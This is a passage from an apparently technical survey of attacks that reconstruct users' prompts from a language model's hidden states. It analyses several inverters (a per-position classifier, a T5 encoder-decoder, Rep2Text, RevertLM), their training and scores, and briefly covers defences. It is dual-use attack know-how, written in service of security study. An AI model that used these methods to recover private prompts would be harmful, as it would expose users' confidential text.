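| Wikipedia | 50.42 | 60.20 | 56.19 | 91.41 | 96.96 | 95.81 | 88.15 |
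| Entities in news | 39.07 | 52.63 | 42.62 | 75.36 | 97.54 | 95.57 | 74.17 |

One of these numbers may be a copying error. The Wikipedia column has 91.41 ± 0.42 in two cells, and either could be wrong. An inverter trained on Wikipedia should recover Wikipedia text at least as well as one trained on news, which scored 96.96. The Wikipedia-trained inverter also does better than the news-trained one on maths problems, which is odd.

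The overall pattern holds without those two cells. The inverter scores 95.78 on code after training on code, but only 55 to 68 after training on anything else. On PIQA, scores range from 61.91 to 94.97 depending on the training text, a difference of 33 points, while the choice among five networks changed the score by seven. Chen and colleagues say that scores across datasets are consistently above 50, but their table has two lower ones, 39.07 and 42.62, both for entities in news.

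Transfer also works better from news to code than from code to news. An inverter trained on news scores 67.54 on code, while one trained on code scores 39.07 on the entities in news. News covers a wide range of ordinary words and names, and code has a narrower vocabulary, so the most likely explanation is that the inverter does badly on tokens it rarely or never saw in training.

The loss function makes this problem hard to avoid. Let s be the score of one vocabulary token at some position and p the probability that the inverter gives it. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to s is p − 1 if that token is the right answer and p if it isn't. Training moves scores against the gradient, so it raises the score of the right token and lowers all the others. A token that never occurs in the training text is never the right answer, so every training example pushes its score down. The inverter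 will then almost never choose it, even when the hidden state clearly identifies it.

The experiment with entities supports this explanation. Chen and colleagues made two altered versions of a news dataset. In one, GPT-4 replaced each marked entity with a random similar one, such as another person's name. In the other, a label for its type replaced each entity. The articles are otherwise the same, so the versions differ mainly in whether the inverter's training data contains names, places and dates.

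After training on articles with replaced entities, the inverter recovered the real ones with a score of 95.57, about two points below the 97.54 it reached after training on the unaltered articles. After training on articles with masked entities, it scored 74.17. An attacker therefore doesn't need to have seen a client's private names, as long as the training text has enough names of the same sort. LLaMA2 splits rarer names into several tokens, and unfamiliar names often consist of familiar pieces, which may also be why the inverter did as well as it did after training on masked text.

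The other rows fit as well. On code and PIQA questions, which contain few names, masking the training text did not lower the score compared with replacing the entities. On Wikipedia, which contains many names, masking lowered the score from 95.81 to 88.15.

Better coverage would be easy to test because the attacker makes the training pairs. Luo and colleagues address the same weakness by running missing tokens through the target model in random sequences. This should also work for a GRU if most of the evidence is in each token's own state. Mixing code, news and questions in one training set would be even simpler, though the paper's table covers only one kind of training text at a time.

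Even a very small training set can be useful if a later step corrects the output. Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, trained BiSR's first stage, an inverter, on just 50 texts similar to the client's, for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The inverter alone reached BLEU scores between 31 and 67. These are averaged over the user's prompts and the model's responses, so they are not comparable with the ROUGE-L scores above. The inverter was more useful as the starting point of a search for input embeddings that reproduce the observed states. On medical questions to Llama-3.2-3B, the inverter alone scored 58, the search alone scored 0.5, and the search starting from the inverter's output scored 85.

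## Translating hidden states with an encoder-decoder model

A per-position classifier can output "New Angeles" because it predicts each token independently of the others. The generation-based inverter that Dong and colleagues published in 2025 uses T5-base, a pretrained encoder-decoder model with 222 million parameters, for the whole inversion. T5-base translates the hidden states token by token, as if they were text in a foreign language. On short prompts like those in its training data, it recovers 97% of tokens from the middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On long prompts, it sometimes omits whole sentences.

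The design suits an attacker who can run texts through the target model but doesn't have its weights, such as an outside auditor.

### How the inverter works

For a 10-token prompt to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the inverter works as follows:

1. The attacker collects the 10 by 4,096 matrix of hidden states after layer 16 of 32.
2. An adapter maps each row to T5-base's width of 768, which gives a 10 by 768 matrix.
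3. T5's encoder processes the ten rows in place of token embeddings. Its attention works in both directions, so every output row can draw on all ten states.
4. T5's decoder writes the text one token at a time. At each step it uses the tokens it has already written and, through cross-attention, the encoder's ten output rows.
5. Greedy decoding continues until the decoder produces an end marker.

In cross-attention, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the decoder supplies the queries, and every decoder position can draw on every encoder position. Let s be the decoder's current vector and e₁ to e₁₀ the encoder's output rows. Leaving out scaling, one attention head computes:

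scoreᵢ = (W₁s) · (W₂eᵢ)

αᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / (exp(score₁) + … + exp(score₁₀))

output = α₁W₃e₁ + α₂W₃e₂ + … + α₁₀W₃e₁₀

If row 4 has a score of 3 and the other nine rows have a score of 0, row 4 gets 69% of the weight. With 999 other rows at 0, the same score gives row 4 only 2%, and it would need a score of about 7.7 to get back to 69%. The decoder therefore has to distinguish the row it needs from the others more sharply as the text gets longer.

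Every decoder layer repeats this calculation for every token, so the hidden states stay available throughout. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* that earlier trained decoders did poorly because they use the states only at the start, so the states' influence fades as the text grows. The best of those decoders recovered 22.8% of tokens from hidden states deep in Llama-65B. Cross-attention removes the problem they describe, so if a T5 inverter still fails on long texts, there must be another cause.

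Dong and colleagues specify only the adapter's input and output widths. A single linear layer from 4,096 to 768 would have about 3.1 million parameters, a small addition to T5's 222 million. They report that the adapter improved F1 by 32.81% on the middle layer of GPT-2, but they don't make clear whether this is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768, the same as T5-base. If they used that version, the states already had the right width without an adapter, and the gain came from translating them into vectors that T5's pretrained layers could use.

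T5 also has its own, smaller vocabulary (about 32,000 tokens, compared with Llama 3's 128,000), so a word that is one token in Llama may be two or three in T5. T5 therefore has to learn which states correspond to which of its own tokens.

### Where the design came from

Morris, Zhao and colleagues, in *Language Model Inversion* (2024), used T5 to recover prompts from the probabilities that a language model gives to each possible next token. For Llama-2 7B, these form one vector of 32,000 numbers, however long the prompt is. T5's encoder expects a sequence of vectors of width 768, so they took the logarithm of each probability, padded the vector with zeros and cut it into 42 pieces of 768 numbers. A separate small network transformed each piece. The encoder then read the 42 results as if they were the embeddings of a 42-token text, and the decoder wrote the prompt, using cross-attention to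 read the encoder's output.

Cutting the distribution into pieces mattered more than any other variation tested. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2 as the target and prompts of up to 16 tokens, the full method reached a BLEU score of 38.5. Projecting the whole distribution to a single vector of T5's width instead lowered BLEU to 4.1. Replacing the 60-million-parameter T5 with a 738-million-parameter one raised BLEU from 38.5 to 47.8, while the size of the target GPT-2 model made almost no difference.

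*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) replaced the probabilities with ordinary text. Its T5 takes as input 64 responses that the target model gave to the same hidden prompt. Dong and colleagues built on this version and added the adapter so that the T5 could take in hidden states.

All three inverters use T5-base and have scores on test prompts from Instructions-2M, a collection of about 2.3 million instructions for chatbots. The table compares the inverters' scores on chat-tuned target models.

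| Inverter | Input | Target model | BLEU | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | One next-token distribution | Llama-2 7B Chat | 58.3 | 23.4 | 75.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 64 responses | Llama-2 7B Chat | 56.8 | 21.1 | 79.5 |
| Dong and colleagues | One hidden state per token | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.7 | 61.4 | 96.9 |

The jump most likely comes from giving the decoder one state per token, although the target models also differ. With this input, the decoder no longer has to infer the whole prompt from indirect evidence.

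Morris and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and Dong and colleagues for one, so more training is not the explanation. That one epoch may have covered only part of Instructions-2M. Dong and colleagues say it took about as many training steps as three epochs on a dataset of 9,485 texts, which would be true of the 30,000 prompts that Zhang and colleagues sampled from the collection but not of all 2.3 million.

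### Results on short prompts

Dong and colleagues also used two other datasets to test the inverter trained on Instructions-2M. NoRobots contains instructions on general topics, and SyntheticGPT contains system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot.

| Test text | Average tokens | BLEU | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions-2M | 26 | 92.73 | 61.38 | 96.87 |
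| NoRobots | 89 | 51.34 | 13.00 | 65.76 |
| SyntheticGPT | 177 | 46.98 | 0.00 | 72.90 |

Length can't be the only cause of the drop, because token F1 is higher on SyntheticGPT than on NoRobots even though SyntheticGPT's texts are twice as long. Those texts are unusually predictable because Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write them all from the same template, which specified a length of about 200 tokens and the same opening words. A decoder that writes fluent English can probably guess much of such a text.

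On Instructions-2M, the inverter recovered 61% of prompts exactly, more than its F1 score would suggest. If 96.87% of tokens were right and errors were independent, about 44% of 26-token prompts would be recovered exactly (0.9687^26). Part of the difference comes from prompts shorter than the average. The rest suggests that errors cluster in a minority of texts, as expected when each token depends on the ones before it.

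### The training text as a prior

Dong and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to explain why unfamiliar text is harder. For a text x, observed hidden states h and an inverter with parameters θ:

p(x | h, θ) = p(h | x, θ) × p(x | θ) / p(h | θ)

The denominator is the same for every candidate text, so the best reconstruction is the one that maximises:

p(h | x, θ) × p(x | θ)

The first factor measures how well the text fits the hidden states. The second is the prior, which is how probable the text was before the inverter received any states, and it depends on the inverter's training text. Suppose the original word is "tuple", a programming term, and the states fit it nine times as well as "couple", but "couple" was 50 times as common in similar contexts in the training text. The odds are then 50 to 9 in favour of "couple", so the inverter writes the wrong word with a probability of about 85%.

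The prior in this formula matters only because a trained inverter approximates how well a text fits the hidden states. Different prompts in principle give different states, so with exact knowledge of the target model, p(h | x) would be zero for every text but the right one, and the prior would have no effect. The poorer the approximation, the more the output depends on what was common in training.

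Some of the errors that Morris and colleagues report show the influence of a strong prior. Their inverter turned a question about John Steinbeck's "Of Mice and Men", published in 1937, into one about J.D. Salinger's "The Catcher in the Rye", published in 1951. It kept the sentence structure and gave the correct date for the new book. In a separate test on prompts with personal details, the inverter for Llama-2 7B recovered 87% of countries but only 1.4% of last names. There are far fewer countries than last names, so a guess based on the prior is much more likely to be right about a country. Their inverter had much less information than one hidden state per token, but the same kind of error can occur wherever the hidden states don't fully determine the text.

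Dong and colleagues' inverter did worst on code. For one prompt containing an SQL table, the output broke down into a long run of unknown-token markers. They conclude that the training data must cover every token in the texts under attack, a requirement that also limits the recurrent inverter.

T5's vocabulary is another possible cause, and more training text would not fix it. T5 learned its vocabulary from ordinary text, and it replaces characters it can't represent with the unknown-token marker. If such characters appear in the training texts, the inverter learns to output the marker. *A Syntax-Guided Multi-Task Learning Approach for Turducken-Style Code Generation* (2023) notes that CodeT5, a version of T5 for programming languages, uses a code-specific tokenizer to handle out-of-vocabulary problems. *RAP-Gen* (2023) reports that this tokenizer also shortens tokenized code by 30% to 45%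 compared with T5's. The standard T5 therefore needs more steps to write the same code, and each step can introduce an error. Using CodeT5 as the inverter would show how much of the failure on code comes from the vocabulary.

A strong prior can also help by filling gaps when the hidden states are damaged. Dong and colleagues tested several defences on Llama-3-8B. Reducing the target's weights to 4-bit precision lowered the inverter's F1 only from 88.8 to 88.6. Adding noise to the input embeddings hardly affected the inverter, even when the noise cut the target's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 65% to below 40%.

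Their evidence on dropout, which sets random values in the hidden states to zero, is weaker. With at least 70% of values zeroed, the target model did little better than guessing on MMLU, while the recovered texts kept a cosine similarity above 70 to the originals. This score compares sentence embeddings and can be high even when the reconstruction is useless. In another of their experiments, output from coding prompts had a cosine similarity of 77 but a BLEU score of 0.13.

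### Long prompts and the training length

For long prompts, Dong and colleagues trained new inverters on only 9,485 texts from NoRobots, each for up to three epochs and with different limits on text length. They tested the inverters on the 100 longest prompts from a set of mental-health questions and a set of coding problems. The table gives token F1. The inverters in the 8B columns were trained on the states of Llama-3.1-8B but tested on those of Llama-3-8B, which made little difference to the results.

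| Training limit (tokens) | Medical, 8B | Medical, 70B | Coding, 8B | Coding, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 54.06 | – | 28.37 | – |
| 256 | 78.56 | 55.56 | 40.63 | 28.52 |
| 512 | 63.32 | 90.75 | 31.45 | 60.44 |
| 1,024 | – | 88.72 | – | 55.62 |

A low limit on the length of training texts may teach the decoder to stop too soon. If no training text is longer than 128 tokens, the end marker always appears by then, and the decoder has no examples of continuing past that point. At test time it could write up to 4,096 tokens, so the output limit did not cause any early stops.

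Two of the scores fit this explanation well. One of the mental-health prompts that Dong and colleagues print is 384 tokens long. An inverter that reproduced its first 128 tokens perfectly and then stopped would get an F1 of 50 and a BLEU of about 14. If it stopped after 256 tokens, it would get 80 and 61. The 8B inverters scored 54 and 10 at the 128-token limit, and 79 and 53 at the 256-token limit. The agreement may be partly luck, because the test prompts vary in length. Inverters can also go past the limit. Ten epochs of training at the 256-token limit raised F1 on the mental-health prompts to about 89, more than an inverter could score on a 384-token prompt if it stopped at 256.

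A limit of 512 was worse than 256 for the 8B model but much better for the 70B model, and early stopping doesn't explain the difference. Dong and colleagues present it as a higher optimal length for the larger model, but it may instead reflect unfinished training. They report that their inverters began to produce usable prompts only around the third epoch, so small differences between runs could determine how far each had progressed by the end. The paper's error margins cover variation among test texts, not among training runs.

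The scores on code are low at every limit. On the 8B model, the best F1 was 40.63 but BLEU was only 2.1, so the inverter recovered some of the right tokens but almost none of the right phrases. Training for ten epochs helped much less on code than on the mental-health prompts. The recurrent inverter did better on code even though it was trained on news, but it used hidden states from a much earlier layer and was tested on different texts.

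### Why sentences go missing

Dong and colleagues found that their gradient-based search left stray foreign words and symbols in the text, while the T5 inverter wrote clean prose but sometimes omitted entire sentences, especially from the middle or end of the prompt. These omissions are harder to spot than stray symbols, so an attacker may never notice them.

Early stopping could explain the missing endings. The middles are probably missing because the decoder loses track of its position in the encoder's output. A per-position decoder moves to the next state automatically, but T5's decoder has to locate the right part of the encoder's output again at every step. T5 adds relative position information in its self-attention layers but not in cross-attention, so the decoder has to locate that part largely by content, such as by matching the words it has just generated.

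Repeated phrases make this harder. Suppose a prompt contains "I told him I was tired" and, five sentences later, "I told him I was leaving". After writing "I told him I was", the decoder has two good matches. If it continues with "leaving", it will probably carry on from the second match and omit the sentences in between. The language model is unlikely to correct this because the result still reads well.

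Teacher forcing does little to train the decoder to avoid such jumps. Dong and colleagues don't name their training loss, but teacher forcing is the standard way to train T5. If the decoder gives the correct word, "tired", a probability of 0.4 and "leaving" 0.6, the loss for that token is −log 0.4, or about 0.9. This is no higher than the loss for a harmless mix-up between two words. Training then supplies "tired", so the decoder predicts the next token from the right place. When the decoder runs by itself, greedy decoding picks "leaving", and the output loses five sentences.

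Even rare skips add up in long texts. If the decoder skips ahead at 2% of sentence endings, a 20-sentence prompt has about a 33% chance of losing some of its text.

### Possible remedies

Exposure bias is the mismatch that arises when a decoder trains on true text but generates from its own output. Researchers disagree about how much harm it does. *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding Steps for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) found that it gets worse as sentences get longer. *Flipped Classroom* (2022) cites a 2019 study by He and colleagues that found its effect on language generation less serious than widely believed.

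The best-known remedy is scheduled sampling, which replaces some of the true tokens in the decoder's training input with the decoder's own predictions. *Dynamic Scheduled Sampling with Imitation Loss for Neural Text Generation* (2023) uses ε for the probability that the decoder receives the true token. In either case, the decoder is trained to predict the true next token. In the translation study, using the decoder's predictions more often at later positions improved BLEU, with larger gains on longer sentences.

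Those results come from translation and may not carry over to missing sentences. Scheduled sampling replaces tokens one for one, so the decoder learns to continue after a wrong word but never trains on text with a sentence missing. Deleting random sentences from the preceding text, while still training the decoder to predict the true next token, would target the problem more directly. This might teach the decoder not to skip further sentences, although it could not restore those already skipped.

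Morris and colleagues tried another way of training on an inverter's own mistakes. They trained a second T5 to output the true prompt from the first T5's guess, the next-token distribution that guess produced, and the distribution they had observed. It reached a BLEU of 58.7 after one round, no better than the original inverter's 59.2, and fell to 56.4 after five. Most of the guesses in its training data had a BLEU below 20, so it had few examples of nearly correct text to fix.

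A simpler approach would be to cut the matrix of hidden states into stretches of about 25 rows and decode each separately. The inverter is accurate at that length, and a jump could then lose only part of one stretch. The training pairs would have to include stretches from the middle of texts, because those states also carry information about what came before. Dong and colleagues did not try this, and they trained on at most 9,485 texts for long prompts, so it's hard to say how much of the failure on long texts comes from the encoder-decoder design and how much from too little training.

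Later inverters keep parts of the design but replace T5's decoder with a larger language model. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025), which reconstructs prompts from a model's text output, keeps a T5 encoder but uses the frozen target model as the decoder. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) moves cross-attention into the adapter, where 64 learned queries extract information from a hidden state. The results become the first 64 input vectors of a decoder-only language model, which writes the text.

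## Feeding hidden states to a pretrained language model as input

T5's decoder receives the hidden states through cross-attention, which decoder-only models such as Llama don't have. But the first layer of any language model takes in vectors, normally token embeddings, and an adapter can supply other vectors in their place. Rep2Text (Zhao et al., 2025) does this with the last token's hidden state. Its adapter turns that one state into a series of artificial embeddings, called pseudo-tokens, from which an ordinary language model generates the text. Vision-language models such as LLaVA take in images in much the same way.

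Rep2Text recovers about half the words of a 16-token Wikipedia passage. The T5 inverter did far better on short prompts, but it received one hidden state per token.

### How the adapter makes pseudo-tokens

Let h be the last token's state and k the number of pseudo-tokens, normally set to the number of tokens in the passage. The adapter computes:

a = GELU(W₁ LN(h) + b₁)

m = W₂a + b₂

xⱼ = LN(Wₛh + gⱼmⱼ), for j = 1 to k

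The first two lines are a two-layer network. LN is layer normalisation, which brings a vector's entries to a standard scale. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. When Llama-3.1-8B is both target and decoder and the passage has 16 tokens, W₁ reduces the 4,096 numbers in h to 2,048. W₂ expands these to 65,536, which the adapter splits into 16 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, m₁ to m₁₆.

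The third line contains the skip connection, Wₛh, which adds the original state to every pseudo-token. Wₛ leaves h unchanged if the two models have the same width, and otherwise is a learned matrix that converts one width to the other. The learned gate g sets how much the two-layer network's output contributes relative to the skip connection. If g were zero, all 16 pseudo-tokens would be identical, because only the network's output differs between them.

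The pseudo-tokens go before a system prompt, with the instruction to reproduce the original text as exactly as possible, and a user prompt such as "What does this embedding reveal about the input sequence?" Because the pseudo-tokens come first, every later position can attend to them, including each token the decoder generates. This keeps the hidden state available throughout, as cross-attention does, without adding layers to the decoder.

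At this size, W₁ has 8.4 million parameters and W₂ has 134 million. Zhao and colleagues varied the width of the middle layer from half to eight times that of h, which made little difference. The number of pseudo-tokens mattered more. On 16-token passages, scores rose as k went from 1 to 16, then fell at 32. More pseudo-tokens also make W₂ larger, but so does a wider middle layer, which hardly helped, so the benefit probably comes from the extra positions. The frozen decoder was trained on inputs with about one word's worth of content at each position, and 16 pseudo-tokens let the adapter spread the passage out in a similar way.

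A decoder may need fewer pseudo-tokens if it is also trained. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a related system that fine-tunes the decoder with LoRA to answer questions about a text of up to 64 tokens from one hidden state. Its validation loss was almost the same with 8, 16 or 64 pseudo-tokens (between 1.68 and 1.69), but rose to 1.74 with 128, twice the maximum text length.

### The training loss

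Rep2Text normally trains only the adapter. The error signal passes back through the decoder, whose weights stay frozen. Training uses teacher forcing and cross-entropy with label smoothing, which gives a small share ε of the target probability to the vocabulary as a whole. If V is the vocabulary size and s is the true token, the target probability q for each token v is:

q(v) = 1 − ε + ε/V if v = s

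q(v) = ε/V otherwise

The loss at that position is the sum of −q(v) log p(v) over the vocabulary, where q(v) is the target probability for token v and p(v) is the decoder's. With ε = 0.075 and Llama 3's 128,000 tokens, the target is about 0.925 for the true token and less than one in a million for each of the others. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the true token's probability approaches 1, but the smoothed loss is lowest at about 0.925 and rises if the adapter makes the decoder more certain than that. Zhao and colleagues use smoothing to prevent overconfidence and to help the adapter handle states that weren't in its training data.

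This loss gives every token the same weight, a more basic limitation that smoothing does not address. One of the 32-token test passages is the opening of an article called "1825 in Wales", which repeats the year in its first sentence. Rep2Text reproduced the passage almost word for word but wrote 1840 both times, and the output still has a ROUGE-1 of 0.91. In training, teacher forcing would have supplied the correct first year, and the decoder could have copied it into the sentence. If an adapter fails to encode the year, the loss therefore increases mainly at the year's first appearance.

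### Scores on Wikipedia passages

The table gives results for four target models on 16-token passages, with each model shown at the layer where its ROUGE-1 is highest. The decoder is always Llama-3.1-8B. ROUGE-1 measures overlap in single words regardless of order, and ROUGE-2 measures overlap in pairs of adjacent words. GPT-4.1-mini rated how well each output preserved the entities and the topic. All scores range from 0 to 1.

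| Target model | Best layer | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Entities | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 of 28 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 32 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 of 32 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-7B | 26 of 28 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

The inverter's design is the same in every row, so switching only the target model can change ROUGE-1 by 0.18. The effect of layer choice also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B's score falls from 0.48 at layer 10 to 0.40 at layer 30, while Gemma-7B's rises from 0.45 at layer 4 to 0.64 at layer 26.

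An output can get a high entity score even when its names are wrong. In one example, Rep2Text turned a list of people called Rob James into a list of people called Mark Jones and still received full marks for entities. The output had the right kind of entity in the right place, which is often preserved even when the exact words are lost. Rep2Text also turned a passage about shipwrecks in September 1842 into one about shipwrecks in January 1840.

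Longer passages are harder to reconstruct. With Llama-3.1-8B as both target and decoder, ROUGE-1 falls from 0.62 at 8 tokens to 0.36 at 64. With Llama-3.2-3B in both roles, ROUGE-1 is 0.30 at both 128 and 256 tokens, but ROUGE-2 is only 0.08 and 0.07. Most of the overlap at those lengths is probably in common words such as "the" and "of", which any two English passages share.

### Decoder size, fine-tuning and training data

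Fine-tuning the decoder or using a larger one changes Rep2Text's scores little. Fine-tuning it with LoRA, after first training the adapter alone, adds 0.03 to ROUGE-1, and part of that gain may come from the second stage's further adapter training and 960,000 additional passages. On Mistral-7B's states after layer 10, decoders with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters all score between 0.47 and 0.52, and the 3-billion-parameter one does at least as well as one with 14 billion. The runs with the larger decoders used different learning rates and batch sizes, so small differences in score are weak evidence about the effect of decoder size.

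Decoder size does seem to matter below 3 billion parameters. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tested four decoders from the Qwen3 family on states from layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B. Token F1 was 0.250 with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.284 with 4 billion and 0.309 with 14 billion. These decoders answer questions, so the larger ones may score higher because they are better at answering. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* separates the two tasks by training its decoders to reconstruct the text and always using the same separate model to answer the questions. After the reconstruction stage, its answers on states from Mistral-Small-24B scored 0.325 with a 0.6-billion-parameter decoder, 0.411 with 4 billion and 0.473 with the 24-billion-parameter target model as decoder.

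The two systems also fine-tune their decoders, so a larger decoder gives them more parameters to train. In the question-answering system, raising the number of LoRA parameters from 33 million to 132 million (with a somewhat larger adapter) lowered validation loss from 1.682 to 1.639. Tripling the adapter's size instead lowered it only to 1.676. Rep2Text's decoders are mostly frozen, and a frozen decoder of any size can use only what the adapter gives it.

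Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of training passages from 10,000 to 640,000. BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their word vectors, rose from 0.636 to 0.798. The last doubling, from 320,000 to 640,000, raised BERTScore by just 0.016 and token F1 from 0.477 to 0.505. The gains seem to be leveling off, but the larger runs used larger batches and fewer passes through the data, so every run made roughly the same number of weight updates, between about 1,900 and 2,500. More passages combined with more updates might have helped more.

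### Does the text come from the vector or the decoder?

A pretrained language model can write a plausible Wikipedia sentence without any hidden state, so part of Rep2Text's score could come from the decoder guessing well. To test this, Zhao and colleagues trained one adapter on matched states and texts, a second on states paired with unrelated texts, and a third to output the words of the matching text in reverse order. Mistral-7B was the target model and Llama-3.2-3B was the decoder.

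| Training pairs | ROUGE-L | Token F1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 0.474 | 0.477 | 0.782 |
| Correct text, words reversed | 0.410 | 0.423 | 0.738 |
| Unrelated text | 0.076 | 0.091 | 0.396 |

The adapter trained on unrelated texts can learn what Wikipedia passages are like in general, but nothing about what a particular state contains. Its ROUGE-L of 0.076 is therefore a fair estimate of what guessing achieves, and most of the score above that must come from the vector. The result for reversed texts supports this, since the score fell by only 0.064 even though a language model's ability to predict the next word is of little use when the words run backwards. Reversal may also offset some of its own harm, because the decoder starts with the end of the passage, which the last token's state probably preserves best.

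The training losses give a rough estimate of how much information the vector supplies. The loss was 3.078 with unrelated texts and 1.329 with the correct ones. If both are ordinary cross-entropies, the difference of 1.749 is about 2.5 bits per token, or 40 bits for a 16-token passage. A decoder that has learned only the general patterns of Wikipedia text would need about 71 bits to determine the passage, so the vector supplies a little over half of them.

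The decoder fills in the rest with plausible text. In a test on short clinical notes, which the adapter had not trained on, the decoder reconstructed a note about "Karen J.", aged 41, with recurrent migraine. It got the age and diagnosis right, but changed the name to "Kaplan, M." and added a medical web address at the start. A reader with only the output could not tell which of these details came from the hidden state.

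Fine-tuning the decoder makes such guesses a bigger problem. When *Universal Activation Verbalizer* removed the pseudo-tokens but kept the fine-tuned decoder, the decoder still did fairly well on classification questions because it had learned what the answers usually look like. It did much worse on questions about specific facts in the text.

### The comparison with Vec2Text

Zhao and colleagues compared Rep2Text with Vec2Text, an inverter designed for sentence embeddings. In Vec2Text, one T5-base model generates a draft of the text from the vector, and a second is trained to correct the draft. For the comparison, they gave Vec2Text the last-token states of Mistral-7B instead of sentence embeddings. Like Rep2Text, Vec2Text converts the vector into 16 input vectors for its language model, so the two systems differ more in the language model they use than in the input it receives. Both were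 trained on Wikipedia passages.

The corrector did not consistently improve on the first guess for Wikipedia text, and it made the results worse for clinical text, even though its training loss had fallen. Rep2Text scored much higher than Vec2Text's first model out of domain. On one-sentence summaries of patient notes, its ROUGE-1 was 0.37 against 0.14, and its topic score was 0.64 against 0.21.

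In this test, Rep2Text's decoder is Qwen-2.5-14B, which is more than 60 times the size of T5-base. Zhao and colleagues argue that size is unlikely to explain the gap, because their 3-billion-parameter decoder did as well as the larger one. But T5-base is far smaller than either, and size did matter among small decoders in the two related systems. The test texts may also have favoured Rep2Text. Qwen-2.5-32B wrote the summaries, and its phrasing is probably easy to predict for Rep2Text's decoder, a smaller model from the same family.

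Freezing the decoder may be the more important difference. Ten epochs of training on Wikipedia change all of T5's weights and could make it worse at writing anything else. Rep2Text's decoder is frozen, so it keeps everything it learned about medical language in pretraining. Testing Rep2Text with a small frozen decoder, or Vec2Text with a frozen T5, would help separate the two explanations.

### The staged inverter for split learning

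*Model Inversion in Split Learning for Personalized LLMs* (2025) also feeds hidden states to a decoder-only model, but it trains that model too. Its inverter, RevertLM, uses GPT-2 XL as the decoder. The hidden states reach GPT-2 XL through a "purification module", which is meant to turn them back into something like input embeddings, and a projection that matches GPT-2 XL's width. The purification module can be a linear map or an autoencoder.

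Training has three steps:

1. The purification module trains by itself on a small auxiliary dataset of embeddings from the target model.
2. GPT-2 XL learns to write the text from the module's output. The loss is teacher-forced cross-entropy plus a term for the decoder's perplexity, which is meant to keep the output fluent.
3. All the parts train together on cross-entropy alone.

The stated reason for the first step is that training everything together from the start would disturb GPT-2 XL's ability to generate text. An untrained adapter produces near-random vectors, so the decoder's weights would start adjusting to inputs that don't yet carry useful information. Rep2Text avoids this by freezing the decoder at least until the adapter is trained.

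The next table gives RevertLM's results with T5 as the target model. PersonaChat consists of casual conversations and averages 12 words per sentence. The Wiki sentences average 18 words and contain over 30 times as many different named entities. GEIA is an earlier inverter that uses a trained decoder to generate text from a sentence embedding.

| Inverter | PersonaChat, ROUGE | PersonaChat, BLEU | Wiki, ROUGE | Wiki, BLEU |
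|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GEIA | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| RevertLM, base version | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| RevertLM, full version | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

RevertLM leads on both datasets, but its score falls by almost three quarters between them. The longer sentences and greater variety of names probably explain the drop. Unfamiliar text can't be the cause, because the attacker trained on text from the same dataset each time. The paper also reports cosine similarities between the original and recovered texts, but these are almost useless here because Vec2Text's Wiki output shares practically no words with the originals and still has a similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.87 for RevertLM.

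With GPT-2 XL as the target, RevertLM scored 0.72 on the states after block 1, 0.62 after block 20 and 0.75 after block 45. When given the feed-forward network's output instead, it scored between 0.12 and 0.14 at all three depths. If that output excludes the incoming vector, that would explain the low scores, because the original token embedding persists mainly in that vector.

None of the paper's experiments removes a training step, so they don't show whether the staging helps. One experiment does compare purification modules, using states from the first layer of a T5 encoder:

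| Version | ROUGE | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Base version | 0.535 | 0.241 |
| With a linear projection | 0.597 | 0.299 |
| With a trained autoencoder | 0.521 | 0.228 |

The linear projection helped, while the autoencoder hurt slightly. After a single layer, a state is still close to its token's embedding, so a linear map may be enough to convert one into the other. The autoencoder might be more useful in deeper layers, where the relation is less simple.

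*Universal Activation Verbalizer* provides better evidence for training in stages. Its first stage is essentially Rep2Text's task, in which the adapter learns to make a frozen decoder reconstruct the text. The second stage trains the adapter and the decoder's LoRA weights together to answer questions. Skipping the first stage lowered every measure of answer quality, whether the second stage used 500,000 or 951,000 questions. Part of the gain from the first stage could come from the extra training rather than the order of the steps.

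*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, whose inverter works from a model's text output, also trains its projection layer alone before training it together with the encoder. Its ablations test the encoder and decoder but not this warm-up. Replacing the frozen decoder with a different language model lowered BLEU from 35.2 to 33.4. Removing the encoder and fine-tuning the decoder to perform the inversion by itself lowered it to 26.5. As in Rep2Text, the choice of decoder mattered less than its input.

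RevertLM is hard to compare directly with Rep2Text because it isn't clear whether its decoder, GPT-2 XL, receives one vector or several. The paper defines the attacker's input as a sequence of hidden states but describes GPT-2 XL's input as "the representation vector". RevertLM does show that feeding hidden states as input works with an older and much smaller decoder, provided the decoder is trained and the text is simple.

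### What a single hidden state costs

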